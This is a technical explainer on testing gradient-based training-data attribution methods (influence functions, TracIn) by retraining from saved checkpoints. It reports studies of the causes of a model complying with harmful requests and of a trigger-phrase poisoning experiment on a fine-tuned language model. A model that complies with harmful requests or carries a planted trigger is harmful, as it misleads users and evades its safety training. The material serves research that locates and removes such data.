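# Testing gradient-based estimates of training-data influence by retraining from checkpoints

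## Training runs, gradients and checkpoints

Training data attribution traces a trained model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from. Researchers use it to find out which data caused a behaviour and whether the model would behave differently without them. The simplest methods search the training data for text that matches a model's output word for word. Gradient-based methods estimate how each example changed the model's parameters and how that change affected a given behaviour, so they can identify influential examples that share no wording with the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, treats text matching as a way to study rote memory and gradient-based methods as a way to study influence.

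Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, used retraining to test which training data caused a fault in the language model OLMo 2. The model refused harmful requests, but complied about 7% of the time when a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words" followed the request. They traced the fault to a late stage of training that used 378,341 preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. In some pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful request. They ranked the pairs by estimated contribution to the fault, then retrained the model from the checkpoint before that stage without the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs. This reduced harmful responses by 63%. Keeping those pairs but swapping the preferred and rejected responses reduced them by 78%. The ranking compared the model's internal activations and used no gradients,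 but retraining can check a gradient-based score in the same way.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested gradient-based influence scores by retraining. They fine-tuned a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were harmful. Dropping a random fifth of the examples barely changed that rate. Dropping the fifth with the highest scores lowered it to about 40%, and dropping the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. All the examples were bad advice, so a filter that only separates good advice from bad would have had little basis for choosing which ones to drop.

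Each of these answers required at least one new training run, and a separate run for every example in a large dataset would take too much compute. It takes less compute to resume a recorded run from a saved checkpoint as a check, once with the data unchanged and once with some examples removed.

### A step of gradient descent

The parameters of a neural network, written $\theta$, are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on an example $z$; for a language model it is high when the model gave the actual next word a low probability. The gradient $\nabla L(z,\theta)$ is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. Moving the parameters a little way against the gradient therefore lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this for a small batch of examples at a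 time. In the form that Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, use, step $k$ is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \frac{\eta_k}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla L(z_{ki},\theta_k),$$

where $B$ is the number of examples in the batch, $z_{ki}$ is the $i$-th of them, and the learning rate $\eta_k$ sets how far the parameters move. An epoch is one full pass through the training data.

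Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters and published its data, its code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. For most of the run, each batch held 1,152 sequences of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). The learning rate rose to 0.00045 over the first 667 steps, then fell slowly to a tenth of that. The run took 80,957 steps and covered 0.89 of an epoch, so the model saw no document twice. Removing a document from such a run changes the data at one point in training. In a run of ten epochs, each document would appear ten times, and removing one appearance would be a different experiment from removing all ten.

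### From gradients to a predicted removal effect

The sum in the SGD formula has a separate term for every example, so the direct share of example $z$ in a step is easy to read off: it moved the parameters by $-\frac{\eta}{B}\nabla L(z,\theta)$. To find what that did to a query $q$, a held-out example whose loss someone wants to explain, one uses the first-order approximation. For a small change $\Delta$ in the parameters,

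$$L(q,\theta+\Delta) \approx L(q,\theta) + \nabla L(q,\theta)\cdot\Delta .$$

The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Replacing $\Delta$ with the share of $z$ gives a change in query loss of $-\frac{\eta}{B}\,\nabla L(q,\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta)$. For instance, if a model has two parameters, the gradient for $z$ is $(3, 1)$, the query gradient is $(2, -1)$ and $\eta/B = 0.01$, then the dot product is $6 - 1 = 5$, so $z$ lowered the query loss by about 0.05 in that step. TracIn, a widely used attribution method, adds up these dot products at several checkpoints.

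The approximation treats the loss as a straight slope, and real losses curve. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes the curvature. For the query loss it supplies the next correction, $\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$, which is small when the step is small. For the training loss it has a more troublesome role, because it also governs how gradients change as the parameters move:

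$$\nabla L(\theta+\Delta) \approx \nabla L(\theta) + H\Delta .$$

Removing an example at step 1,000 slightly changes the parameters at step 1,001, which slightly changes the gradient of every example in that batch, and so on to the end of the run. A dot product taken at step 1,000 does not include these changes to later gradients. The Hessian for OPEN-1B would have about $2.6\times10^{18}$ entries, too many to write out. It is still usable because a computer can multiply the Hessian of one example's loss by a given vector in about the time it needs to compute a gradient. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) builds its method on this fact.

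The quantity to predict is the removal effect,

$$R(z) = L(q,\theta_{-z}) - L(q,\theta),$$

where $\theta_{-z}$ are the parameters after training without $z$. A positive value means that the query loss is higher without the example, so the example helped. In the two-parameter case above the predicted removal effect is $+0.05$. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, put the subtraction in the same order. Koh and Liang start from the opposite change and ask what happens when an example gains weight, so their influence scores need a factor of $-1/N$, with $N$ the number of training examples, before they predict a removal effect.

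The size of the change matters as well as its sign. Gradient-based methods usually compute a derivative, the rate at which the query loss responds to a tiny change in an example's weight, and then assume the same rate holds all the way to full removal. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) distinguish three interventions: removing an example, reweighting it and replacing the data mixture. They warn that an estimate for one does not justify acting on another. They also point out that an example can have helped a great deal in the past but be worth little in future training, because the model has already learned what the example provides. Other gradient-based methods try to divide the credit for a fall in loss among the examples, but an example's fair share need not match the effect of removing it.

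### AdamW and the contents of a checkpoint

Few large models train with plain SGD. Deng and colleagues describe AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, introduced, as the de facto standard. AdamW keeps a running average $m$ of the batch gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, and moves each parameter by the first divided by the square root of the second. It also shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, which is the weight decay. With $g_k$ for the batch gradient and every operation taken entry by entry,

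$$\begin{aligned} m_k &= \beta_1 m_{k-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_k, \qquad v_k = \beta_2 v_{k-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_k^2,\\ \theta_{k+1} &= (1-\eta_k\lambda)\,\theta_k - \eta_k\,\frac{\hat m_k}{\sqrt{\hat v_k}+\varepsilon}. \end{aligned}$$

The hats mark a rescaling that corrects for both averages starting at zero, $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. Loshchilov and Hutter kept the decay out of $g_k$ because the division would otherwise weaken it for parameters that tend to have large gradients.

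AdamW makes attribution harder than SGD does in two ways. First, an example continues to affect updates after its own step. OPEN-1B used $\beta_1 = 0.9$, so a gradient enters $m$ with weight 0.1, has weight 0.09 at the next step, and takes seven steps to deliver a little more than half of its total contribution. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, its contribution to $v$ takes 14 steps to halve; with the default of 0.999 that Loshchilov and Hutter gave, it takes 693. Second, the squaring and the division mix each example with the rest of its batch and with earlier batches, so the update has no separate term for each example. For a single SGD step, subtracting an example's share from the parameters is exactly equivalent to removing the example from the batch, but Deng and colleagues conclude that this no longer holds for AdamW.

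A checkpoint must also contain the two averages and the step count. Suppose someone saves only $\theta$ and restarts AdamW with empty averages and the step count at zero. On the first step, the rescaled $\hat m$ equals the gradient and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ equals its absolute value. Apart from the decay, every parameter whose gradient is well above $\varepsilon$ in magnitude then moves up or down by almost the full learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. In the parent run (the recorded run whose examples are under study), positive and negative gradients from different batches would have partly cancelled in $m$, so most parameters would have moved less. The restarted run therefore diverges from the parent run on its first step, even with unchanged data.

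In *Saving and Loading Models*, a tutorial for the PyTorch software library, Inkawhich (2018) therefore tells users who want to resume training to save the optimizer's state with the parameters, and notes that the resulting file is often two to three times larger than the model alone. The difference is larger for OPEN-1B because Donaghy and colleagues store each parameter in 16 bits and each of its two averages in 32. The parameters take up roughly 3 gigabytes and the averages 13.

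A run that loses its averages usually recovers, so saving them may not always be worth the disk space. *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?* (2026) tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, using SGD with momentum, a relative of AdamW that keeps only a running sum of past gradients. Restarts that kept this sum reached 86.07% accuracy and restarts that dropped it reached 85.50%, a difference within the experiment's noise. This result is reassuring for someone who wants a good final model, but much less so for someone measuring a removal effect, because the effect of one image among tens of thousands will usually be far smaller than half a percentage point.

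Resuming a run exactly also requires the position in the data and the state of the random-number generators, so that the same batches arrive in the same order. Even then, the results of two replays can differ in their last digits, because computers round after each addition and different hardware adds long sums in different orders. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every sum. They trained in seven segments, each started from a saved checkpoint, and checked the restarts by comparing digital fingerprints of the overlapping steps. Most published runs lack such strict controls, though Deng and colleagues found that errors from rounding and hardware were small compared with those from the attribution formulas.

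### Comparing predicted and measured effects

Attribution scores often come in arbitrary units, so researchers mostly ask whether a method puts the examples in the right order. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$. One ranks the examples by score, ranks them again by measured removal effect, takes the difference $d$ between the two ranks of each example, and computes

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

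for $n$ examples without ties. Five invented examples show how it works.

| Example | Score | Measured removal effect | Rank by score | Rank by effect | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.030 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.004 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.011 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 0.1 | −0.002 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | −0.2 | 0.001 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no relation. Because $\rho$ compares only the order, it is unaffected by the scores here being far larger than the effects, or by D and E having the wrong sign. A high value supports using a method to choose which examples to drop, but not to predict how much the loss will change. High values are also more likely to occur by chance in small samples. Of the 120 possible orderings of five items, eight give 0.8 or higher.

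### The classical influence function

The best-known gradient-based prediction makes no use of the training run at all. Koh and Liang took the influence function from robust statistics. It assumes that training has reached the unique set of parameters $\theta^*$ that minimises the average loss over all $N$ examples. Taking a little weight away from $z$ shifts that minimum slightly, and the shift gives a predicted removal effect of

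$$R(z) \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla L(q,\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss at $\theta^*$. Its inverse gives more weight to directions in which the other examples put up little resistance. For logistic regression, a simple model with a single optimum when suitably regularised, Koh and Liang found that the formula closely matched actual retraining. Large neural networks break the assumption. They have many optima, and training normally stops before it reaches any of them; the Hessian may then have no inverse, or may curve downwards in some directions, and as *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes, the formula is then undefined. Practitioners patch the Hessian to get a number anyway. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that such numbers matched retraining poorly for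 multilayer networks. The formula also has no place for the optimizer, or for the step at which an example appeared. Methods that follow the run step by step grew out of these gaps, and they need no optimum, only a record of the run.

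## What a restart from a checkpoint measures

A record of the run also lets researchers test a predicted removal effect by experiment. The experiment, a checkpoint restart, has four steps.

1. Restore the full saved state from a checkpoint before the point where the data will change.
2. Replay the recorded batches in their original order, with the original learning rate at every step, and measure the query loss at a chosen step. This run is the control.
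3. Restore the same checkpoint and replay the same batches with some examples removed or altered.
4. Measure the query loss at the same step and subtract the control's loss from it.

The control should be a new replay, not the loss logged in the parent run. The control and the run with changed data then use the same software and hardware, so the measured effect doesn't include differences from the original machine. The horizon is the number of steps between the data change and the measurement.

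The smallest change is to drop one example from one update. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, define its effect for plain SGD. Suppose example $z$ belongs to the batch $\mathcal{B}_s$ at step $s$, and the run ends at step $T$. Without $z$, the parameters follow a new path $\theta'$:

$$\begin{aligned}\theta'_{s+1} &= \theta_s - \eta_s \sum_{x\in\mathcal{B}_s,\;x\neq z}\nabla L(x,\theta_s),\\ \theta'_{k+1} &= \theta'_k - \eta_k\sum_{x\in\mathcal{B}_k}\nabla L(x,\theta'_k)\qquad (k=s+1,\dots,T-1).\end{aligned}$$

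The single-occurrence removal effect is

$$R_s(z) = L(q,\theta'_T)-L(q,\theta_T).$$

Wang and colleagues call it trajectory-specific leave-one-out, or TSLOO. The second line evaluates the later gradients at $\theta'_k$, so the effect includes every change that the missing example causes in later updates. The effect also depends on when the example appears in training, so two copies of a document at different steps can have different effects. The classical influence function gives both copies the same score because it uses only the final model.

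Wang and colleagues rule out measuring this effect exactly at scale because each example would require a new training run. Starting from a checkpoint reduces the computation, since the two runs are identical until step $s$. With OPEN-1B's checkpoints, a test with a horizon of 1,000 steps would require at most about 1,100 steps per replay instead of the whole run. The test would measure the effect at that horizon, with $\theta_{s+1000}$ in place of $\theta_T$, but the effect may shrink or grow before the run ends.

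### Other changes to the data

Removing every occurrence of an example from a ten-epoch run requires restarting from a checkpoint saved before the first occurrence. A restart halfway through would leave the effects of the first five occurrences in the parameters. The effect of removing all ten need not equal the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. When one occurrence is missing, the model can learn most of the same thing from the other nine, so each individual effect may be close to zero even when the combined effect is large. The same applies to groups of different examples whose content overlaps.

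Reweighting multiplies an example's gradient by a factor. A factor of zero removes the example, and a factor of two doubles its contribution. Relabelling keeps the example but changes its target, so the altered run loses the effect of the old target and gains the effect of the new one. Xiao and Aranguri relabelled preference pairs by reversing them, which reduced harmful responses more than dropping the pairs did.

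### Batches, step counts and learning rates

An experimenter who removes an example from a batch of $B$ must decide what to do with its place. Suppose the batch has four examples and the learning rate is 0.04. The dot product with the query gradient is 5 for the removed example's gradient $g_z$, 4 for the full batch's average gradient $\bar g$, and 7 for the gradient $g_r$ of a possible replacement. To first order, the three usual choices lead to different results after one SGD step.

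| Treatment of the batch | Change in the parameters | Change in query loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the place empty, still divide by $B$ | $\frac{\eta}{B}\,g_z$ | +0.050 |
| Leave the place empty, divide by $B-1$ | $\frac{\eta}{B-1}\,(g_z-\bar g)$ | +0.013 |
| Fill the place with another example | $\frac{\eta}{B}\,(g_z-g_r)$ | −0.020 |

The same example looks very helpful, slightly helpful or harmful depending on how its removal is handled. Keeping the divisor measures the example's own contribution, as does Wang and colleagues' definition, which adds up gradients without dividing. Shrinking the divisor compares the example with the average of its batch, and refilling the batch compares it with its replacement. Larger batches make all three numbers smaller but leave their proportions much the same. Within one batch, keeping the divisor and shrinking it rank the examples identically, because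 shrinking it subtracts the same average from each. The rankings can differ for examples from different batches.

Removing many examples also shortens training, because a smaller dataset takes fewer steps to pass through. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on storing gradients in compressed form, includes retraining tests with both single and large removals. For single removals, each deletion reduced a batch from eight examples to seven and left the later batches in place, so the number of steps stayed the same. For large removals, the experimenters filtered the chosen text blocks out of the full corpus and trained for the same three epochs. Dropping a quarter of the 232,585 blocks cut training from about 87,000 steps to about 65,000. Dropping the highest-scoring quarter raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 13.1, but part of that rise may come from the shorter training. As the paper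 notes, comparisons between two scoring methods that remove equal numbers of blocks do not have this problem.

The number of steps also affects the learning rate, because many schedules lower it gradually to a minimum at the last planned step. If the experimenter recomputes such a schedule for a shorter run, the model trains on the remaining examples at different learning rates, and the measured effect includes that change. A replay avoids this by using the logged learning rate for each step. Deng and colleagues treat batch composition, data order and learning rates as details that a replay of the log can match.

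### Restarts, full retraining and averages over seeds

If we remove a single occurrence of an example at step $s$, restarting from just before that step gives the same result as retraining from scratch with the same random seed, apart from rounding. Both show how this run would have gone without that update. If an example appears many times, removing it completely requires retraining from scratch or from a checkpoint before its first appearance. A later restart shows what would have happened if the example had been removed from that point on, which may be more useful for deciding what to do with a half-trained model.

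Someone who wants to know whether an example generally helps this kind of model needs more than one run. Bae and colleagues define the expected effect as

$$R_{\text{avg}}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[L(q,\theta(\mathcal{D}\setminus\{z\},\xi))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[L(q,\theta(\mathcal{D},\xi))\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training set and $\xi$ stands for the random choices in training, such as the initial parameters and the order of the data. An example can help in one run and do harm in another, so its average effect may be near zero although its effect on a particular model is real. Conversely, a method can predict the average well and still fail to explain the one model that a company has deployed. Training further from the final parameters without the example is a different test again, and its result may mostly reflect the extra training.

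### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers often remove large groups of examples and average over seeds so that the effects can be measured. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) summarises such an experiment. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training set, train several models on each and average their query loss. The prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the examples left out of it. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the measured changes in query loss, usually averaged over many queries. Researchers often sum the scores of the included examples instead and compare the sums with how well the model does on the query. This reverses both rankings, so the correlation is the same.

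Suppose six examples, A to F, have the scores 0.05, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01, 0 and −0.01. Four experiments each remove three of them, with these invented results:

| Removed | Sum of scores | Measured rise in query loss | Rank by sum | Rank by rise | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, F | 0.07 | 0.05 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A, D, E | 0.06 | 0.03 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| B, C, E | 0.05 | 0.08 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| C, D, F | 0.02 | 0.01 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

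The squared differences add up to 6, so the LDS is $1-36/60=0.4$. Removing B, C and E did the most damage, although their total score was the third highest. This could happen if B and C contain the same fact, so that the model loses it only when both are removed. A sum of individual scores can't represent that. Four subsets are also far too few, since 9 of the 24 possible orders would give an LDS of 0.4 or more. Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets and trained between 5 and 100 models on each, which came to 2,000 training runs for CIFAR-10 alone.

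The subset runs can start from a checkpoint instead of from scratch, with examples removed only from the data that comes after the checkpoint. The LDS then applies only to that stretch of training. Either way, a high LDS supports using a method to compare large groups of examples. It is weaker evidence that the method can predict the effect of one example in one update.

### Noise in single removals

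Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how often the effect of removing one image stands out from the randomness of training. They used small training sets, with 150 images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 500 from CIFAR-10, so that they could test every training image against every test image. For each removal, they trained a small network from ten random seeds and kept the last five checkpoints of each run, which gave 50 models with the image and 50 without it. A statistical test gave a p-value, the probability of an average effect at least that far from zero if the image had no effect. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05 to call an effect statistically significant.

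When the runs started from different initial parameters, the mean p-value was 0.331 on MNIST and 0.692 on CIFAR-10. When they shared initial parameters and differed only in how the data was batched, it dropped to 0.025 and 0.487. Initialisation was therefore the larger source of noise, but on CIFAR-10 batching alone was enough to hide most effects. With fixed initial parameters on MNIST, the mean p-value also rose with model size, from 0.025 for a two-layer network to 0.370 for a three-layer network and 0.786 for a fine-tuned vision transformer. A minority of image pairs showed stable effects, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend evaluating attribution methods on those.

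These figures probably overstate the noise in a well-matched experiment. The test compared every model trained with the image against every model trained without it, so most of the 2,500 comparisons also involved two different seeds. *LoRIF* tested single removals by training both models in each pair from the same initial parameters on the same batches, then averaging the difference over 50 such pairs. This took 2,550 training runs to measure 50 removals from a set of 1,024 text sequences. The averaged effects had a mean rank correlation of 0.40 with the paper's scores, so they contained some signal. The effect of one sequence in a normal corpus would be much smaller, and Bae and colleagues found that the LDS fell sharply when each subset left out only one example.

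A replay removes more noise than averaging does, because the control and the altered run share their starting point, their batches and every random draw. The remaining variation comes from rounding and hardware, and it limits how small an effect the replay can measure. A loss near 3, stored in 32 bits, can change only in steps of about 0.0000002, and small differences in the parameters can grow over thousands of updates. Running the unchanged control several times shows how large this variation is, and a removal effect smaller than that cannot be measured. The limit matters most when testing a nearly exact formula, because the formula's own errors may be just as small. Replay also does not make a result general, so a ranking from one seed may not hold for another.

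Noise does not account for all the disagreement between scores and retraining. In an MNIST experiment, Nguyen and colleagues averaged each of three gradient-based scores over models with different initial parameters and found that none correlated with the average effect of removing a training image. The scores did correlate with the effect of taking one extra training step on the image, so they may have been reasonable estimates of that effect instead.

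### Counterfactual specifications

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that researchers often mistake a difference in targets for an error in approximation. In their framework, an example's influence is defined only once someone specifies the behaviour to explain, the change to the data, and the training process that produces the new model. For a checkpoint restart, these might be the query loss, the removal of one occurrence of the example, and a replay of 1,000 steps.

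They tested how much each choice matters on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They used regularised logistic regression, whose single optimum let them compute most of the effects almost exactly. For each query, they ranked 1,000 training examples, changed one of the choices and ranked them again. They did the same with a small neural network on CIFAR-10, using 500 examples. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

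| Rankings compared | $\tau$, FashionMNIST | $\tau$, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on query loss and on the raw score for the correct class | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| Effect on query loss and on the correct class's lead over its closest rival | 0.747 | 0.944 |
| Removing an example and giving it a large extra weight | 0.771 | 0.060 |
| Effect after one training step and after five | 0.957 | 0.970 |
| Effect after one training step and after full re-optimisation | 0.043 | 0.058 |

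The last two rows show how the ranking depends on the horizon of a restart. One step and five steps gave almost the same ranking, but one step and full re-optimisation, which Li and colleagues calculated with the inverse Hessian, gave nearly unrelated rankings. A method could therefore predict short restarts perfectly and still be useless for predicting where training would settle. With the specification held fixed, the gradient approximations agreed well with the exact effects for small changes and less well for larger ones.

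The figure of 0.060 for removal and extra weight on CIFAR-10 is harder to interpret. The two effects had the same sign for only 11% of examples, whereas unrelated signs would typically agree about half the time. A shift common to all the examples could produce this pattern, for instance if the network had not finished training and kept improving during the test. The FashionMNIST result is better evidence that reweighting and removal differ. There, a small extra weight gave 0.980 and a large one gave 0.771.

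Li and colleagues also tested whether these choices matter for using the scores to clean data. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the labels wrong, removed the 10% of images that TracIn ranked most harmful and retrained from scratch. Accuracy rose by 1.06 percentage points when they computed the TracIn scores from the loss on trusted images, and by 3.20 points when they used the classifier's raw score for the correct class instead. The loss worked better for another method, so no measure of behaviour was best for every method.

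In a second test, they fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions. They poisoned 500 of these by pairing a trigger phrase in a particular context with a wrong answer, and the model learned to give the wrong answer in 80.9% of such cases. When they used TracIn to score the examples by their effect on the answer token, 84% of the top tenth were poisoned, compared with 50% when they used the loss on the whole response. Retraining without the top tenth from the answer-token ranking reduced the rate of wrong answers to 5.3%, close to the 5.0% they got by removing all the poisoned examples. This is strong evidence that the ranking found the cause of the behaviour. But because they removed the examples as a group, the test doesn't show whether TracIn can predict the size of each one's effect.

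### When the model shapes its own later data

In all of these tests, the later data stays the same whatever the model learns. This is not true of reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own actions, or of other training that uses the model's own outputs. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, argues that replaying logged data cannot, in general, identify an example's effect in such settings.

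1. The data that the learner collects next depends on its current parameters.
2. An example therefore affects the final model in two ways: it changes what the learner takes from later data, and it changes which later data the learner collects.
3. The effect of interest includes both. It is the change in the expected final result if the history up to and including the example stays as it was, the example has a different weight in the update, and the learner then collects new data.
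4. Replays show how the final result responds along fixed sequences of later data. Even replays of every possible sequence, together with the original probability of each, leave out how those probabilities depend on the learner's parameters.
5. Two environments can agree on everything that replays reveal and differ in that dependence.
6. No calculation from replays alone can therefore recover the effect in every environment.

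The product rule of calculus separates the two parts of the effect. Let $h$ be the history up to and including the example, $c$ a possible sequence of later data, and $1+\epsilon$ the example's weight. Let $p_\epsilon(c\mid h)$ be the probability of that sequence and $F_\epsilon(h,c)$ the final result of training on it. At $\epsilon=0$, the effect of a small change in weight is

$$\sum_c p_0(c\mid h)\,\frac{dF_\epsilon(h,c)}{d\epsilon}\;+\;\sum_c \frac{dp_\epsilon(c\mid h)}{d\epsilon}\,F_0(h,c).$$

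The first sum is the average replay effect. The second comes from the change in the data the learner collects, and replays contain no information about it.

Rege proves the fifth premise with a learner that takes two steps. The learner's state is a single number, which the first example sets to $\epsilon$, the change in that example's weight. In the original run, $\epsilon=0$. The environment then produces a 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-\gamma\epsilon})$ and a 0 otherwise, and that digit is the final result. The number $\gamma$ is a property of the environment and is not in the log. In the original run, both digits have probability one half for every value of $\gamma$. A replay holds the digit fixed, so the first example's measured effect is always zero. A small change in the example's weight actually changes the expected result by $\gamma/4$ per unit. Ignoring the example completely ($\epsilon=-1$)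 changes the expected result from 0.5 to 0.018 if $\gamma=4$ and to 0.982 if $\gamma=-4$.

The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends on the third premise. Someone who only wants to know how the logged data shaped this model can leave out the second sum, and a replay then gives the right answer. A replay also gives the right answer for ordinary training on a fixed corpus, where the second sum is zero because nothing the model learns changes the later batches. The result also concerns what one can learn from logs. An experimenter who still has access to the environment can restart from a checkpoint, let the altered model collect new data and average over many such runs.

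Rege identifies two further cases in which logs are enough, or nearly enough. In the first, the learner affects later data only through its choice of actions, and the probabilities of those actions are known. One can then weight each logged sequence by the ratio of its probability under the altered learner to its probability under the original. This works only if the original learner had some chance of producing every sequence that the altered one might. Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts with a fixed grader seems to fit, although for long outputs these ratios can become extreme and the estimates unreliable. In the second case, learning rates are small and no action is close to certain or impossible. For the two-action learner that Rege analyses, the gap between the replay effect and the full effect then shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

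With large learning rates, the two effects can have opposite signs. Rege gives formulas for a learner that chooses between two actions and updates more strongly when an unlikely choice is rewarded. Suppose the first action is always rewarded and the second is rewarded 95% of the time. The learner has just received a reward for the first action, and its next learning rate is 2. Giving that reward slightly more weight lowers the final probability of choosing the first action in an average replay, at a rate of 0.012 per unit of weight. If the learner can choose again, the same change raises that probability at a rate of 0.25, because it makes the learner more likely to choose the first action next and receive another reward for it.

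## Adding up gradient agreement at checkpoints: TracIn

TracIn divides the fall in query loss over a training run among the examples that the run used. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from an idealized score for a run that trains on one example at a time. An example gets credit for the drop in query loss at every step that uses it. If $z_t$ is the example at step $t$,

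$$\text{TracInIdeal}(z,q)=\sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\big[L(q,\theta_t)-L(q,\theta_{t+1})\big].$$

A positive score means that the example helped, as with the removal effect. Suppose the query loss starts at 2.0 and goes to 1.5, 1.6, 1.2 and 1.1 as training uses examples A, B, A and C. Then A scores $0.5+0.4=0.9$, B scores −0.1 and C scores 0.1. The scores add up to 0.9, which is the whole drop from 2.0 to 1.1. Pruthi and colleagues state this as a lemma for any such run:

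$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{TracInIdeal}(z_i,q)=L(q,\theta_0)-L(q,\theta_T).$$

The proof sums over all examples. Each step uses exactly one example, so the sum counts every step once. The loss after each step cancels against the loss before the next, leaving only the first and last losses.

Removal effects don't follow this rule. A's score of 0.9 doesn't mean that the final loss would have been 0.9 higher without A, because B and C would have updated a different model. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains that most definitions of influence change the training set, whereas TracIn keeps it fixed and divides the change in the model among the training steps. *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists TracIn as a method that doesn't estimate the effect of leaving an example out.

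The idealized score has no obvious extension to batches, since a batch produces one change in loss and many examples share it. The first-order approximation solves this, because it turns the change into a sum with one term per example:

$$L(q,\theta_t)-L(q,\theta_{t+1})\approx\frac{\eta_t}{B}\sum_{z\in\mathcal{B}_t}\nabla L(q,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

Pruthi and colleagues give each example its own term and add up the terms over all the steps that used it:

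$$\text{TracIn}(z,q)=\frac1B\sum_{t:\,z\in\mathcal{B}_t}\eta_t\,\nabla L(q,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

The lemma now holds only approximately because it omits terms of order $\eta_t^2$. Some of these terms involve products of two different examples' gradients, so they can't be assigned to either example alone. First-order in-run Data Shapley, a method for dividing credit among examples, gives the same scores through a different derivation. Each term in an example's score also estimates how dropping the example from one batch, with the divisor unchanged, would affect the query loss one step later. It doesn't include the example's effect on later updates.

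### The checkpoint sum

This version still needs the parameters at every step. The practical version, TracInCP, uses $k$ saved checkpoints at steps $t_1,\dots,t_k$:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z,q)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(q,\theta_{t_i})\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_{t_i}).$$

It rests on three assumptions:

- Training visits each example exactly once between one checkpoint and the next.
- The learning rate stays constant between checkpoints.
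- The gradients at the first checkpoint after a visit are close to those at the visit itself.

The formula also omits the factor $1/B$, which doesn't affect a ranking when all batches have the same size but is needed to predict the size of an effect.

The first assumption suits a run of many epochs with a checkpoint at the end of each, but not a run like OPEN-1B, which saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and used no document twice. A sum over its roughly 800 checkpoints would count each document about 800 times. To estimate a document's effect in that run, one would keep only the checkpoint nearest to the step that used it.

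Pruthi and colleagues offer a second reading of the formula that avoids this problem, in which the score approximates the influence an example would have had if training had visited it at each checkpoint. This reading also applies to examples that were never in the training set. Removing such an example would change nothing, so its score can't predict a removal effect. They also see an advantage in the checkpoint sum ignoring the order in which the run visited the examples, because another run would use a different order. Ignoring the order brings the score closer to an effect averaged over data orders and further from the effect of removing a single occurrence, which depends on the training step.

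Pruthi and colleagues advise taking checkpoints where the loss is falling steadily, because the loss fluctuates early in training and the gradients are tiny after convergence. They warn that the final model alone can give noisy scores, and on MNIST a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the every-step score than the last checkpoint did. Some later comparisons, including *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) and *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025), use only the final checkpoint but still call the method TracIn, so a poor result for "TracIn" there is weak evidence against summing over checkpoints. The single-checkpoint dot product does badly on restarts, where Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) measured an LDS near zero in *MathaMAGICal*.

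### The original experiments

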